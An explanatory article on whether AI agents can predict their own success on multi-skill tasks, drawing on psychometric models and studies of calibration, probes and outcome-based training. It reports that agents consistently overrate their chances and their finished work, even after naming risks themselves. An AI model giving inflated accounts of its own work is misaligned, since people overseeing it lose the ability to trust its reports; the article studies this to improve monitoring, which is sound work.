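# Can AI agents forecast their own success on tasks that combine several skills?

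## Skills, tasks and forecasts of success

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine and responding to what they return. People who give work to an agent want to know beforehand how likely it is to succeed, and one way to find out is to ask the agent. But most tasks require several skills. Fixing a bug, for example, requires finding the cause in unfamiliar code and writing a change that leaves everything else working. An agent may judge its ability at each of these skills fairly well and still misjudge its chance of fixing the bug.

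Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and what they reveal about test takers, has long dealt with a similar problem, because a single exam question may require several skills. Psychometricians have proposed competing rules for how those skills combine. Under some, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, while under others every required skill is essential. Researchers now apply both kinds of rule to language models.

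### How a task divides into skills

A skill here is a kind of operation or knowledge that a task can require and that an examiner can also test alone. A task is a piece of work that the agent either completes or fails. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at a task as a trajectory, which is a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations, with one yes-or-no outcome for the whole. This record does not identify skills, so somebody has to decide which actions use the same skill.

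Researchers can disagree about which skills even a school arithmetic problem requires. One question in K. K. Tatsuoka's 20-item fraction test, a standard data set in psychometrics, is 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, solve it with four skills. The pupil borrows one from the 4, which gives 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, then separates whole numbers from fractions, subtracts to get 1 9/12, and reduces the result to 1 3/4. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) examines an earlier coding of the same test with eight skills. That coding treats simplifying before the subtraction and reducing the answer after it as separate skills, and it adds others, such as finding a common denominator.

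Neither list is wrong. Zhang and colleagues call the matching of skills to questions by experts "largely subjective", and experts who agree on a list of skills can still disagree about which questions require them. For example, 4 4/12 − 2 requires fraction subtraction under one convention, because it is a question of that type, but not under another, because the pupil never subtracts one fraction from another.

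A longer list of skills is also harder to test. With eight skills, each either present or absent, a pupil can have any of 256 profiles, but the fraction test can sort these into only 58 groups. Only one question requires simplifying before subtracting, one of the eight skills, and that question also requires three others.

Researchers who analyze language models make the same choices on a larger scale. For *SkillEval* (2026), Arda, Zheng and colleagues had a language model name the skills behind 9,523 benchmark questions, which produced 13,276 different labels. After trying numbers from 50 to 500, they merged the labels into 100 skills as a compromise between readability and predictive performance. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of the 780 pairings of a skill with a question that they checked, so the labels are mostly sensible, though the number 100 is still a choice. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed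 Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) started with a mathematics benchmark that has seven official question types and ended with 28 groups. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that the eight question types of a planning benchmark correspond to eight underlying abilities, and they settled on two.

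A forecast computed from a list of skills may change when an analyst splits one skill into two, even though the agent's real chance of completing the task stays the same.

### Three different estimates of competence

The phrase "how good the agent is at this skill" can refer to three quantities, and they are not interchangeable.

The simplest measure of a skill is the standalone success rate, which is how often the agent succeeds when tested on that skill alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) defines it, for small operations on strings of digits, as the probability that the model's output equals the correct result when the prompt invokes that one skill. Shifting left, for example, should turn 26647378 into 66473782. The rate can be measured by counting successes, but Arda and colleagues point out that a plain average depends on the mix of easy and hard items, so an agent that scores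 90% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 60% on a hard test.

Ability is an attempt to remove that dependence. It is an unobserved number, inferred from many answers, on a scale that also holds the difficulty of each question. To get from this scale to a probability, psychometricians use the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.90 at x = 2.2 and about 0.10 at x = −2.2. In the simplest model that Huang and colleagues consider, an agent of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). The agent therefore has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty. An agent of ability 2.2 succeeds about 90% of the time at difficulty 0 and about 55% of the time at difficulty 2.

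Inverting the same curve converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A success rate of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 2.2, and a rate of 0.60 becomes 0.41. Rates below one half become negative.

Mastery is a version of ability in which the agent either has the skill or lacks it. A probability of mastery is a degree of belief that the agent has the skill. The terms are easy to confuse because in knowledge tracing, a method common in tutoring software, "ability" means the probability of mastery, as Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024) explain in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*. Knowledge tracing allows for slips, where someone who has the skill still gets the answer wrong, and for lucky guesses by someone who lacks it.

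Suppose an examiner is 90% sure that an agent has mastered a skill, that masters slip 10% of the time and that non-masters guess correctly 20% of the time. The expected success rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. After many more answers, the examiner's probability of mastery may approach 1, but a master's success rate stays at 0.90.

A rule designed for one of these quantities can fail badly when given another. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time at each of two skills, and every question and the task that combines the skills have difficulty 0. The agent's ability at each skill is then −2.2. A rule that adds the abilities and applies the logistic function gives σ(−4.4), a forecast of about 1%. If someone enters the two success rates of 0.1 instead, the rule gives σ(0.2), or 55%. Because success rates are never negative, this mistake always produces a forecast of at least 50%,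 however weak the agent is.

### Forecasts before, during and after an attempt

A task-level forecast is an agent's stated probability that it will complete the whole task. Its meaning depends on when the agent makes it, because the agent has different information at each stage. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts at different stages of software repair. A separate copy of the model made each forecast, so it was in effect predicting whether an agent built on the same model would succeed. Before the attempt, the copy could read the task and browse the code but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished repair.

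In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave a model software tasks with a budget of 70 tool calls. They asked it for a new forecast of its success after every call and a last one after it had submitted its answer.

An in-advance forecast must be made before the agent has attempted any part of the task. Many current models reason at length before they reply, so on a short task such a model could work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their experiments on single-step tasks. This is less of a problem on long tasks, because the agent cannot finish them without using its tools.

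A forecast made during an attempt can be about the agent's next step or about the whole task. An agent can be correctly confident that its next command is right while the task as a whole is heading for failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) writes that existing training methods score an agent's confidence at each step against whether that step was correct. Hathidara instead scores confidence at each step against the final outcome of the task, which is what a task-level forecast predicts.

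### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the agent completes about 70% of the tasks it gave a 70% chance. They discriminate if successes receive higher forecasts than failures. In the invented example below, three forecasters, X, Y and Z, each predict the outcomes of the same six attempts.

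| Attempt | Outcome | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| 2 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| 3 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1/3 |
| 4 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2/3 |
| 5 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1/3 |
| 6 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1/3 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

X is perfectly calibrated because half of the attempts succeed, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. Y ranks every success above every failure but is far too optimistic. Z is calibrated and partly distinguishes successes from failures.

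Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated and observed frequencies. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. For Y, with one bin for each stated value, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.85, and the ECE is 0.45. If all six forecasts shared a bin, the ECE would be 0.40. This dependence on the choice of bins is a known weakness, and Lin and colleagues note that it can change which of two methods looks better.

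The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins. It falls when calibration improves and when the forecasts better separate likely successes from likely failures. Z therefore scores better than X, although both have an ECE of zero. Y scores worse than X despite a perfect ranking.

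AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well forecasts rank successes above failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every forecast doesn't change the AUROC.

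Calibration is therefore much easier to fix after the fact. Kaddour and colleagues took the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, made after attempting each task and adjusted them with a fitted logistic curve, a technique called Platt scaling. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at a weak 0.58 because a rising curve cannot change the order of the forecasts. Someone with a record of past outcomes can use this method to correct an agent's uniform overconfidence, but it won't help them identify which tasks the agent will fail.

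### One task, two skills, four forecasts

Consider an agent that succeeds at skill A 90% of the time and at skill B 60% of the time, each tested alone. A task needs both. Four simple calculations offer themselves as the in-advance forecast:

| Candidate | Forecast | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Average: (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.75 | the task turns out to call for only one of the skills, with equal chances of either |
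| Minimum: the lower of 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.60 | the agent succeeds at A every time it succeeds at B |
| Product: 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.54 | success at A makes success at B neither more nor less likely |
| Either skill: 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 | 0.96 | one skill is enough, and failure at A makes failure at B neither more nor less likely |

All four also rest on the assumption that the agent performs each skill as well within the task as it does alone.

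If that assumption holds, two of the candidates can be ruled out. The figure of 0.96 is the success rate for a different task, in which either skill alone is enough. The average is too high, because an agent cannot succeed at both skills more often than it succeeds at the weaker one. The two rates alone limit the answer to between 0.50 and 0.60.

Strength in one skill may still offset weakness in another. Additive rules in psychometrics add abilities, here 2.2 and 0.41, rather than averaging success rates, and then subtract the difficulty of the task itself. With a difficulty of 0 the forecast is 0.93, and with a difficulty of 2.4 it is 0.55, almost the same as the product of the two success rates. A single success rate on the combined task therefore cannot show which kind of rule is right, because an additive rule with a suitable difficulty would match it. Telling the rules apart requires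 answers from many agents with different mixtures of strengths.

The disagreement can change whether the agent attempts even this small task. If failure is serious enough that the agent should go ahead only with a chance of success above 70%, it would attempt the task if it used the average and hand it over if it used the product.

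## What agents predict when asked for a single number

People usually ask an agent for one probability that it will complete the whole task, without telling it how to arrive at that number. Researchers have tested these forecasts since at least 2022, first on single questions and later on long tasks that need tools. Agents nearly always overestimate their chances, and their forecasts are only moderately good at separating the tasks they will complete from those they will fail.

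### From trivia questions to software repair

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The model wrote 30 answers to each training question, and the share that were correct was the target for its prediction. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, made well-calibrated forecasts with an AUROC of 0.864.

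The ability carried over only partly to other kinds of question. After training on trivia alone, the same model reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Adding arithmetic, Python and a word-prediction test to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, although the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

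Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that a model can forecast well by learning how hard questions are in general, without learning anything about itself, a problem that recurs in later work. They therefore compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model predicted its own results slightly better than the other's, so the forecasts reflected some self-knowledge.

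Barkan and colleagues gave their models no such training and asked only for a probability. In their first experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and then attempted the tasks separately. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, though several of their models still had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

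Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new forecast after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix reported problems in real software projects. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked through 499 tasks. For most models, the forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

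The models' ability to tell successes from failures, measured by AUROC, also changed during the run. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to complete, which raised their AUROC at first. Then their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they were failing, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved during the run. For four of the ten models, the forecast after submission ranked tasks significantly better than the one after the first tool call. The models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

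In a separate experiment on accepting paid contracts, some models lowered their forecasts after failing, but all of them remained overconfident.

### Before, during and after a repair

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A typical solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. A separate copy of each model made the forecasts.

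| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Mean forecast** | | | |
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
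| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Each model's advance forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast equal to its own overall success rate. The models' forecasts had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5. The constant forecasts would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively.

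The ranking figures are imprecise because each model completed only 22 to 35 of the tasks. For forecasts made before the attempt, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5. For forecasts made afterwards, the intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 and 0.42 to 0.67, respectively. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, but no individual difference was statistically significant.

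Surprisingly, seeing the finished repair didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one task on the web browser qutebrowser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and identified the main risk, which was not knowing a setting's exact name. After reading a tidy repair, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the repair failed.

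The forecasts fell during the attempt, and by the three-quarter mark Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic. Average confidence in successful and failing attempts stayed within 0.05 of each other, so the drop would do little to help a monitor identify failing attempts. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a copy inspecting unfinished work that it had not done itself. The models and tasks also differed.

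Kaddour and colleagues then told the copy to look for bugs before giving its forecast. For a repair to the website Open Library, the copy had forecast 85% after an ordinary review. When told to look for bugs, it found a function that would still leave out the new field, and it lowered its forecast to 25%. The repair failed. On average, the instruction lowered forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

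When an agent's forecasts are too high, lowering them improves calibration even if looking for bugs reveals nothing. To find out whether the search added information, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far forecasts fell on successful and failed repairs. For GPT-5.2-Codex the drop was 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so the instruction to look for bugs lowered its forecasts without better separating successes from failures. Platt scaling corrected its overconfidence far better. The drop was 0.05 on successes and 0.18 on failures for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.08 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.5. Looking for bugs seems to have given those two models some information about whether their repairs worked, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

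Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Before the attempt, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was correct in only 13% of those cases.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

An agent might forecast better if its training rewarded good forecasts. Hathidara tried this in October 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent completed about 20% of the games. With every action it also stated the probability c that it would finish the game. In the basic version, the reward for a forecast was

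1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance. If that chance is 20%, a forecast of 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and a forecast of 0.8 earns only 0.48.

Hathidara tested four versions of this reward. Over all steps, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, since its average forecast fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The AUROC results are more informative because lowering every forecast by the same amount cannot improve them.

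A high AUROC can still have three sources, which Hathidara separates. The agent may recognize easy tasks. It may notice that this particular attempt is going well. Or its forecasts may simply follow the step number, which predicts the outcome because successful and failed attempts differ in length. Restricting which steps the analyst compares can remove one or two of these sources:

| Comparison | Before training | After training (four versions) |
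|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt against any failed one, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| The same, first three steps only | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average forecast for each task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

A rule that uses only the step number, giving each later step a lower forecast, scores 0.817 over all steps on the untrained agent's attempts. This is higher than the agent's own score both before and after training. In the first three steps, the rule does no better than chance, and the trained agent does clearly better than both the rule and the untrained agent.

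The early gain comes mostly from recognizing difficult tasks. Ranking tasks by their average forecast became more accurate in all four versions, although only one improvement was statistically significant. The forecasts showed no reliable gain in distinguishing between attempts at the same task.

At the first step, every attempt at a task looks the same to the agent, so it can learn a lot about the task but almost nothing about the particular attempt. After training, the first forecast's AUROC for ranking attempts across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but its ability to rank attempts at the same task stayed near chance.

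Training also teaches the agent to base its forecast on the difficulty of the task more than on how its attempt went. The agent made six attempts at each task, and when all six failed, the reward pushed the forecasts for all of them down, regardless of what the agent did in each one. The agent can learn how a good attempt differs from a bad one only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

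This evidence does not rule out that agents can learn to predict whether a single attempt will succeed. The comparison within tasks used only 15 to 20 tasks with mixed outcomes, so the margins of error are wide. In TextWorld, another text game, training improved the within-task AUROC for the first few steps, but it stayed close to 0.5, and Hathidara could not establish that the reward for good forecasts had caused the gain.

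Training had mixed benefits for someone who wants to act only on confident forecasts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Among the top 25%, it rose from 36% to between 42% and 45%. But training did not help a coarser policy of attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest average forecasts. The success rate under that policy was 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards, compared with 20% for attempting every task. The untrained agent could already sort whole tasks fairly well once it had taken a few steps.

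### Outside predictors and internal activations

Forecasts can also come from predictors that judge an agent from outside. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictors on records in which the same model attempted the same task several times. In one example, an agent completed one task from the software project Django in nine out of ten attempts and another in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's average success rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, even though it can't distinguish which attempts at either task will fail.

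The same thing happens in large collections of attempts. In 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama models, a predictor based only on how often each model had failed each task on other attempts scored 0.945. The same predictor scored exactly 0.5 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task. A predictor given the first five turns of each attempt scored 0.686 overall and 0.543 on these within-task comparisons. The within-task score was 0.653 after 20 turns, so the course of an attempt does eventually become informative.

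How soon that happens depends on the agent. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, the figure within tasks stayed near 0.5 throughout the first 20 turns. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were harder to foresee for more capable models. This is a correlation, and the models differed in other ways, but it is evidence against the idea that better agents will be easier to monitor early on.

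A task's difficulty can be predicted before an agent begins. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues in which a predictor using features of each task reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, or 0.786 from the problem description alone. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, forecasting their own success in advance, reached 0.62 and 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks and agents differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but an agent's forecast of its own success may be less useful than a record of how other agents did on similar tasks.

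A model's internal workings can also contain information that its stated forecast lacks. In recordings of the untrained Qwen agent, Hathidara compared stated forecasts with token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Lower entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in the shopping simulation WebShop, compared with 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 for the stated forecasts. Training on recorded attempts raised the stated forecasts' scores to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, and they overtook entropy. A formula using only the step number and output length still did better than the trained forecasts in ALFWorld and TextWorld.

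Other researchers use probes, simple statistical models that predict an outcome from the numbers a network computes internally (its activations). *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two kinds of probe on three open coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the probes predicted success better than methods based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on database tasks, the best probe scored 0.842 and the best other method scored 0.743.

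Mammen and colleagues did not ask the models to predict their own success, so their results don't show whether probes beat a model's own forecasts. Their probes also used activations from the completed run. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) use activations from the end of the instructions, before the model has written anything, so their predictions are real forecasts. These forecasts got worse when the model reasoned at length. For success rates, the decline was steeper when a small neural network replaced the probe, which suggests that the information itself had become harder to extract.

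Probes have the same limit as the other early predictors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two open models, each of which attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. Over the first ten turns, the average AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. For one of the models, they could rule out values above about 0.55. The activations did almost perfectly predict which software project the agent was working on. Mammen and colleagues recorded only one attempt at each task, so their higher figures may also reflect differences between tasks.

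Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, had five models attempt customer-service and other tool-use tasks, then make three more attempts at each. Agreement between the attempts was often the best predictor of success. Among methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess its finished work was the strongest in most settings. No method worked reliably for every model and type of task, and repeated attempts cannot replace a forecast made before the task begins.

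### Models of late 2026

The newest models are much more capable but still overrate their work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could test their work on practice cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones. After each run, the model read the log and forecast its score on the hidden cases, on a scale from 0 to 100.

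All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon overestimated the most, by 40 points. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. The score fell inside the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%, so nearly all the ranges that missed were too high.

These forecasts did help distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Early forecasts and probes barely helped with this, but the models making these forecasts had a finished product and a full record of their own tests.

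Cole and colleagues also asked the models to forecast their scores on the practice cases, which helped narrow down where the optimism came from. On 14 tasks, the models predicted their practice scores closely. They expected to score 7 points lower on the hidden cases but actually scored 20 points lower. On these tasks, they mainly misjudged how well their work would carry over to new conditions. The agent mentioned this risk in half of the runs, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

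Agents can be too pessimistic about how long a task will take them. *AgentTime* (October 2026) compares the time that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast for each of 222 tasks with the time they took. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

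Cole and colleagues collected the forecasts after the run, so their results don't show how well the models of late 2026 can predict success before they start.

### What a single number hides

A forecast of 73% against a success rate of 35%, the average for GPT-5.2-Codex after its repairs, can arise in several ways. Suppose that every task needs three skills and that, unless the skills interfere with one another, success at one makes success at the others neither more nor less likely. Three imaginary agents then make different mistakes and end up with almost the same figures:

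| What goes wrong | True standalone rate for each skill | Rate the agent believes | How the agent combines the rates | Forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the wrong rule | 70% | 70% | average | 70% | 34% |
| The agent overrates its skills | 70% | 90% | product | 73% | 34% |
| The skills interfere with one another | 90% | 90% | product | 73% | 35% |

Each agent needs a different remedy. One should multiply its estimates for each skill instead of averaging them, and another needs its record on each skill. The third already estimates each skill accurately and multiplies correctly, so it needs data on how often it succeeds when the skills are combined. Lowering all the forecasts would improve each agent's calibration but wouldn't show which mistake it had made.

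The same ambiguity affects comparisons between tasks. An agent may rank tasks badly because it doesn't know which skills it lacks, or because it doesn't see how much one weak skill can lower its chance of success. The second forecast that Cole and colleagues requested shows how splitting a forecast into parts can locate an error, but it separated practice cases from hidden ones, not individual skills. Locating errors by skill would require a forecast and a standalone success rate for every skill in a task, and none of these studies collected them.

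## Additive combination, where strength offsets weakness

Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that infers abilities from test answers, usually combines several abilities by adding them. Psychometricians call this rule compensatory because strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

### From one ability to several

In the simplest model, σ(θ − b), questions differ only in difficulty. But some questions separate strong agents from weak ones better than others, so most analysts give each question a weight, a. The formula becomes σ(a(θ − b)), or σ(aθ − d) with d = ab. The larger the weight, the more sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

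For a task that uses two skills, each ability gets its own weight:

P = σ(a1·θ1 + a2·θ2 − d)

P is the probability of success, and θ1 and θ2 are the agent's abilities at the two skills. The weights a1 and a2 measure how much each ability matters for this task, with zero meaning not at all, and d is the task's difficulty. Each additional skill adds another term. Some authors write + d instead of − d, so that a larger d means an easier task.

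The weights determine how much of one skill can make up for a lack of another. Briggs's *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a tutorial on a statistics package, uses an invented question with weights of 0.55 and 0.30 and a difficulty of 0.88. An agent whose abilities are both 0 has a 29% chance of answering it correctly. To reach 50%, the agent could gain 1.6 units of the first ability or 2.9 units of the second. It could also gain some of each, as long as the weighted gains add up to 0.88. On a graph with one ability on each axis, all the agents with a 50% chance therefore lie on a straight line.

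### Two agents with the same forecast

In one example, a specialist has abilities of 2 and −1, and a balanced agent has abilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Both skills have a weight of 1, and the task has a difficulty of 0.

| | Specialist | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Standalone success rates at difficulty 0 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.62 and 0.62 |
| Average of the success rates | 0.57 | 0.62 |
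| Sum of the abilities | 1 | 1 |
| Additive forecast, σ(1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The additive rule gives both agents the same forecast because it uses only the weighted sum. Averaging the success rates favors the balanced agent. The S-shaped curve flattens toward the top, so having 1.5 more units of the first ability raises the specialist's success rate less than having 1.5 fewer units of the second lowers it.

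The balanced agent's forecast is higher than either of its success rates because a difficulty of 0 describes a fairly easy task. With a difficulty of 1, both forecasts would fall to 0.50.

The specialist's forecast is harder to accept. The specialist succeeds at the second skill only 27% of the time, so it could not complete 73% of tasks that required both skills at the level of the standalone test. The forecast can be right only if the specialist can often manage without the second skill, or if the task demands less of that skill than the test did.

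The formula also lets enough strength in one skill offset any weakness in the other. An agent with abilities of 6 and −5 would get the same forecast of 0.73, although it would almost never succeed at the second skill alone. The formula gives no reason to work on the weaker skill first, because raising either of the specialist's abilities by one unit would lift its forecast to 0.88.

### When strength can offset weakness

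The additive rule is plausible when an agent can reach the same result in different ways. For example, an agent that reads unfamiliar code poorly may still find the cause of a bug by running more experiments. One skill can also partly substitute for another. An agent that doesn't remember how a software library works can look it up, which takes time and may introduce mistakes, but the agent can still succeed.

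The additive rule doesn't quite fit when either skill is sufficient by itself. Suppose the two agents above can each try both skills separately, and failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at the other. The specialist then succeeds 91% of the time and the balanced agent 86%, because one strong skill helps more than two moderate ones. The additive rule fits cases where both skills contribute but neither is essential or sufficient by itself.

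Additive combination is implausible when a task has a step the agent cannot avoid. If the instructions are in Japanese and the agent can't read Japanese, being a better programmer won't help. Briggs describes a reading question that requires two kinds of word knowledge, so a student who lacks either one gets it wrong. For such questions, psychometricians have an alternative model that multiplies together a separate probability for each skill.

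Many agent tasks probably combine both patterns. Tools may offer several ways to carry out each step, but the agent still has to complete every step.

### Why a fitted ability may not be a skill

So far, each ability has stood for a known skill. In an exploratory analysis, researchers choose only the number of abilities, and a computer estimates all the weights from the answers. But the answers can't determine what the abilities represent.

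To see why, replace the two abilities in the example with their sum and their difference:

| | Skill 1, skill 2 | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Abilities** | | |
| Specialist | 2, −1 | 1, 3 |
| Balanced agent | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Weights** | | |
| Question that uses only skill 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Question that uses only skill 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Task that uses both | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

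Both descriptions give exactly the same forecasts, so no set of answers could be evidence for one over the other. On a question that uses only skill 1, for instance, the specialist's weighted sum is 2 in the first description and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 in the second. But in the second description, the task that uses both skills appears to depend on a single ability, which might be called overall strength.

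Infinitely many other descriptions would work equally well. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, note that the answers determine the abilities and weights only up to a transformation of this kind. Software usually narrows the choice by requiring the abilities to be uncorrelated and equally spread, but rotating the axes preserves both properties.

Briggs shows how confusing the result can be. The data are 4,493 students' answers to 20 reading questions, ten about the parts of words and ten about sentences. The first fit gave every question a negative weight on the first ability, as if more ability led to more mistakes. Rotating the axes made all the weights positive without changing any prediction. Analysts often choose the rotation that makes the weights easiest to interpret, but being easy to interpret doesn't show that the resulting abilities are real skills.

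The same problem arises with language models. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 112 language models to ten benchmarks. Their method places each question in a space of abilities according to its text and which models answered it correctly. They then sorted the questions of MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, into 57 groups. The match between groups and subjects scored only 0.38 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). One virology question, about how common a disease is, lined up closely with arithmetic because its answer is a ratio.

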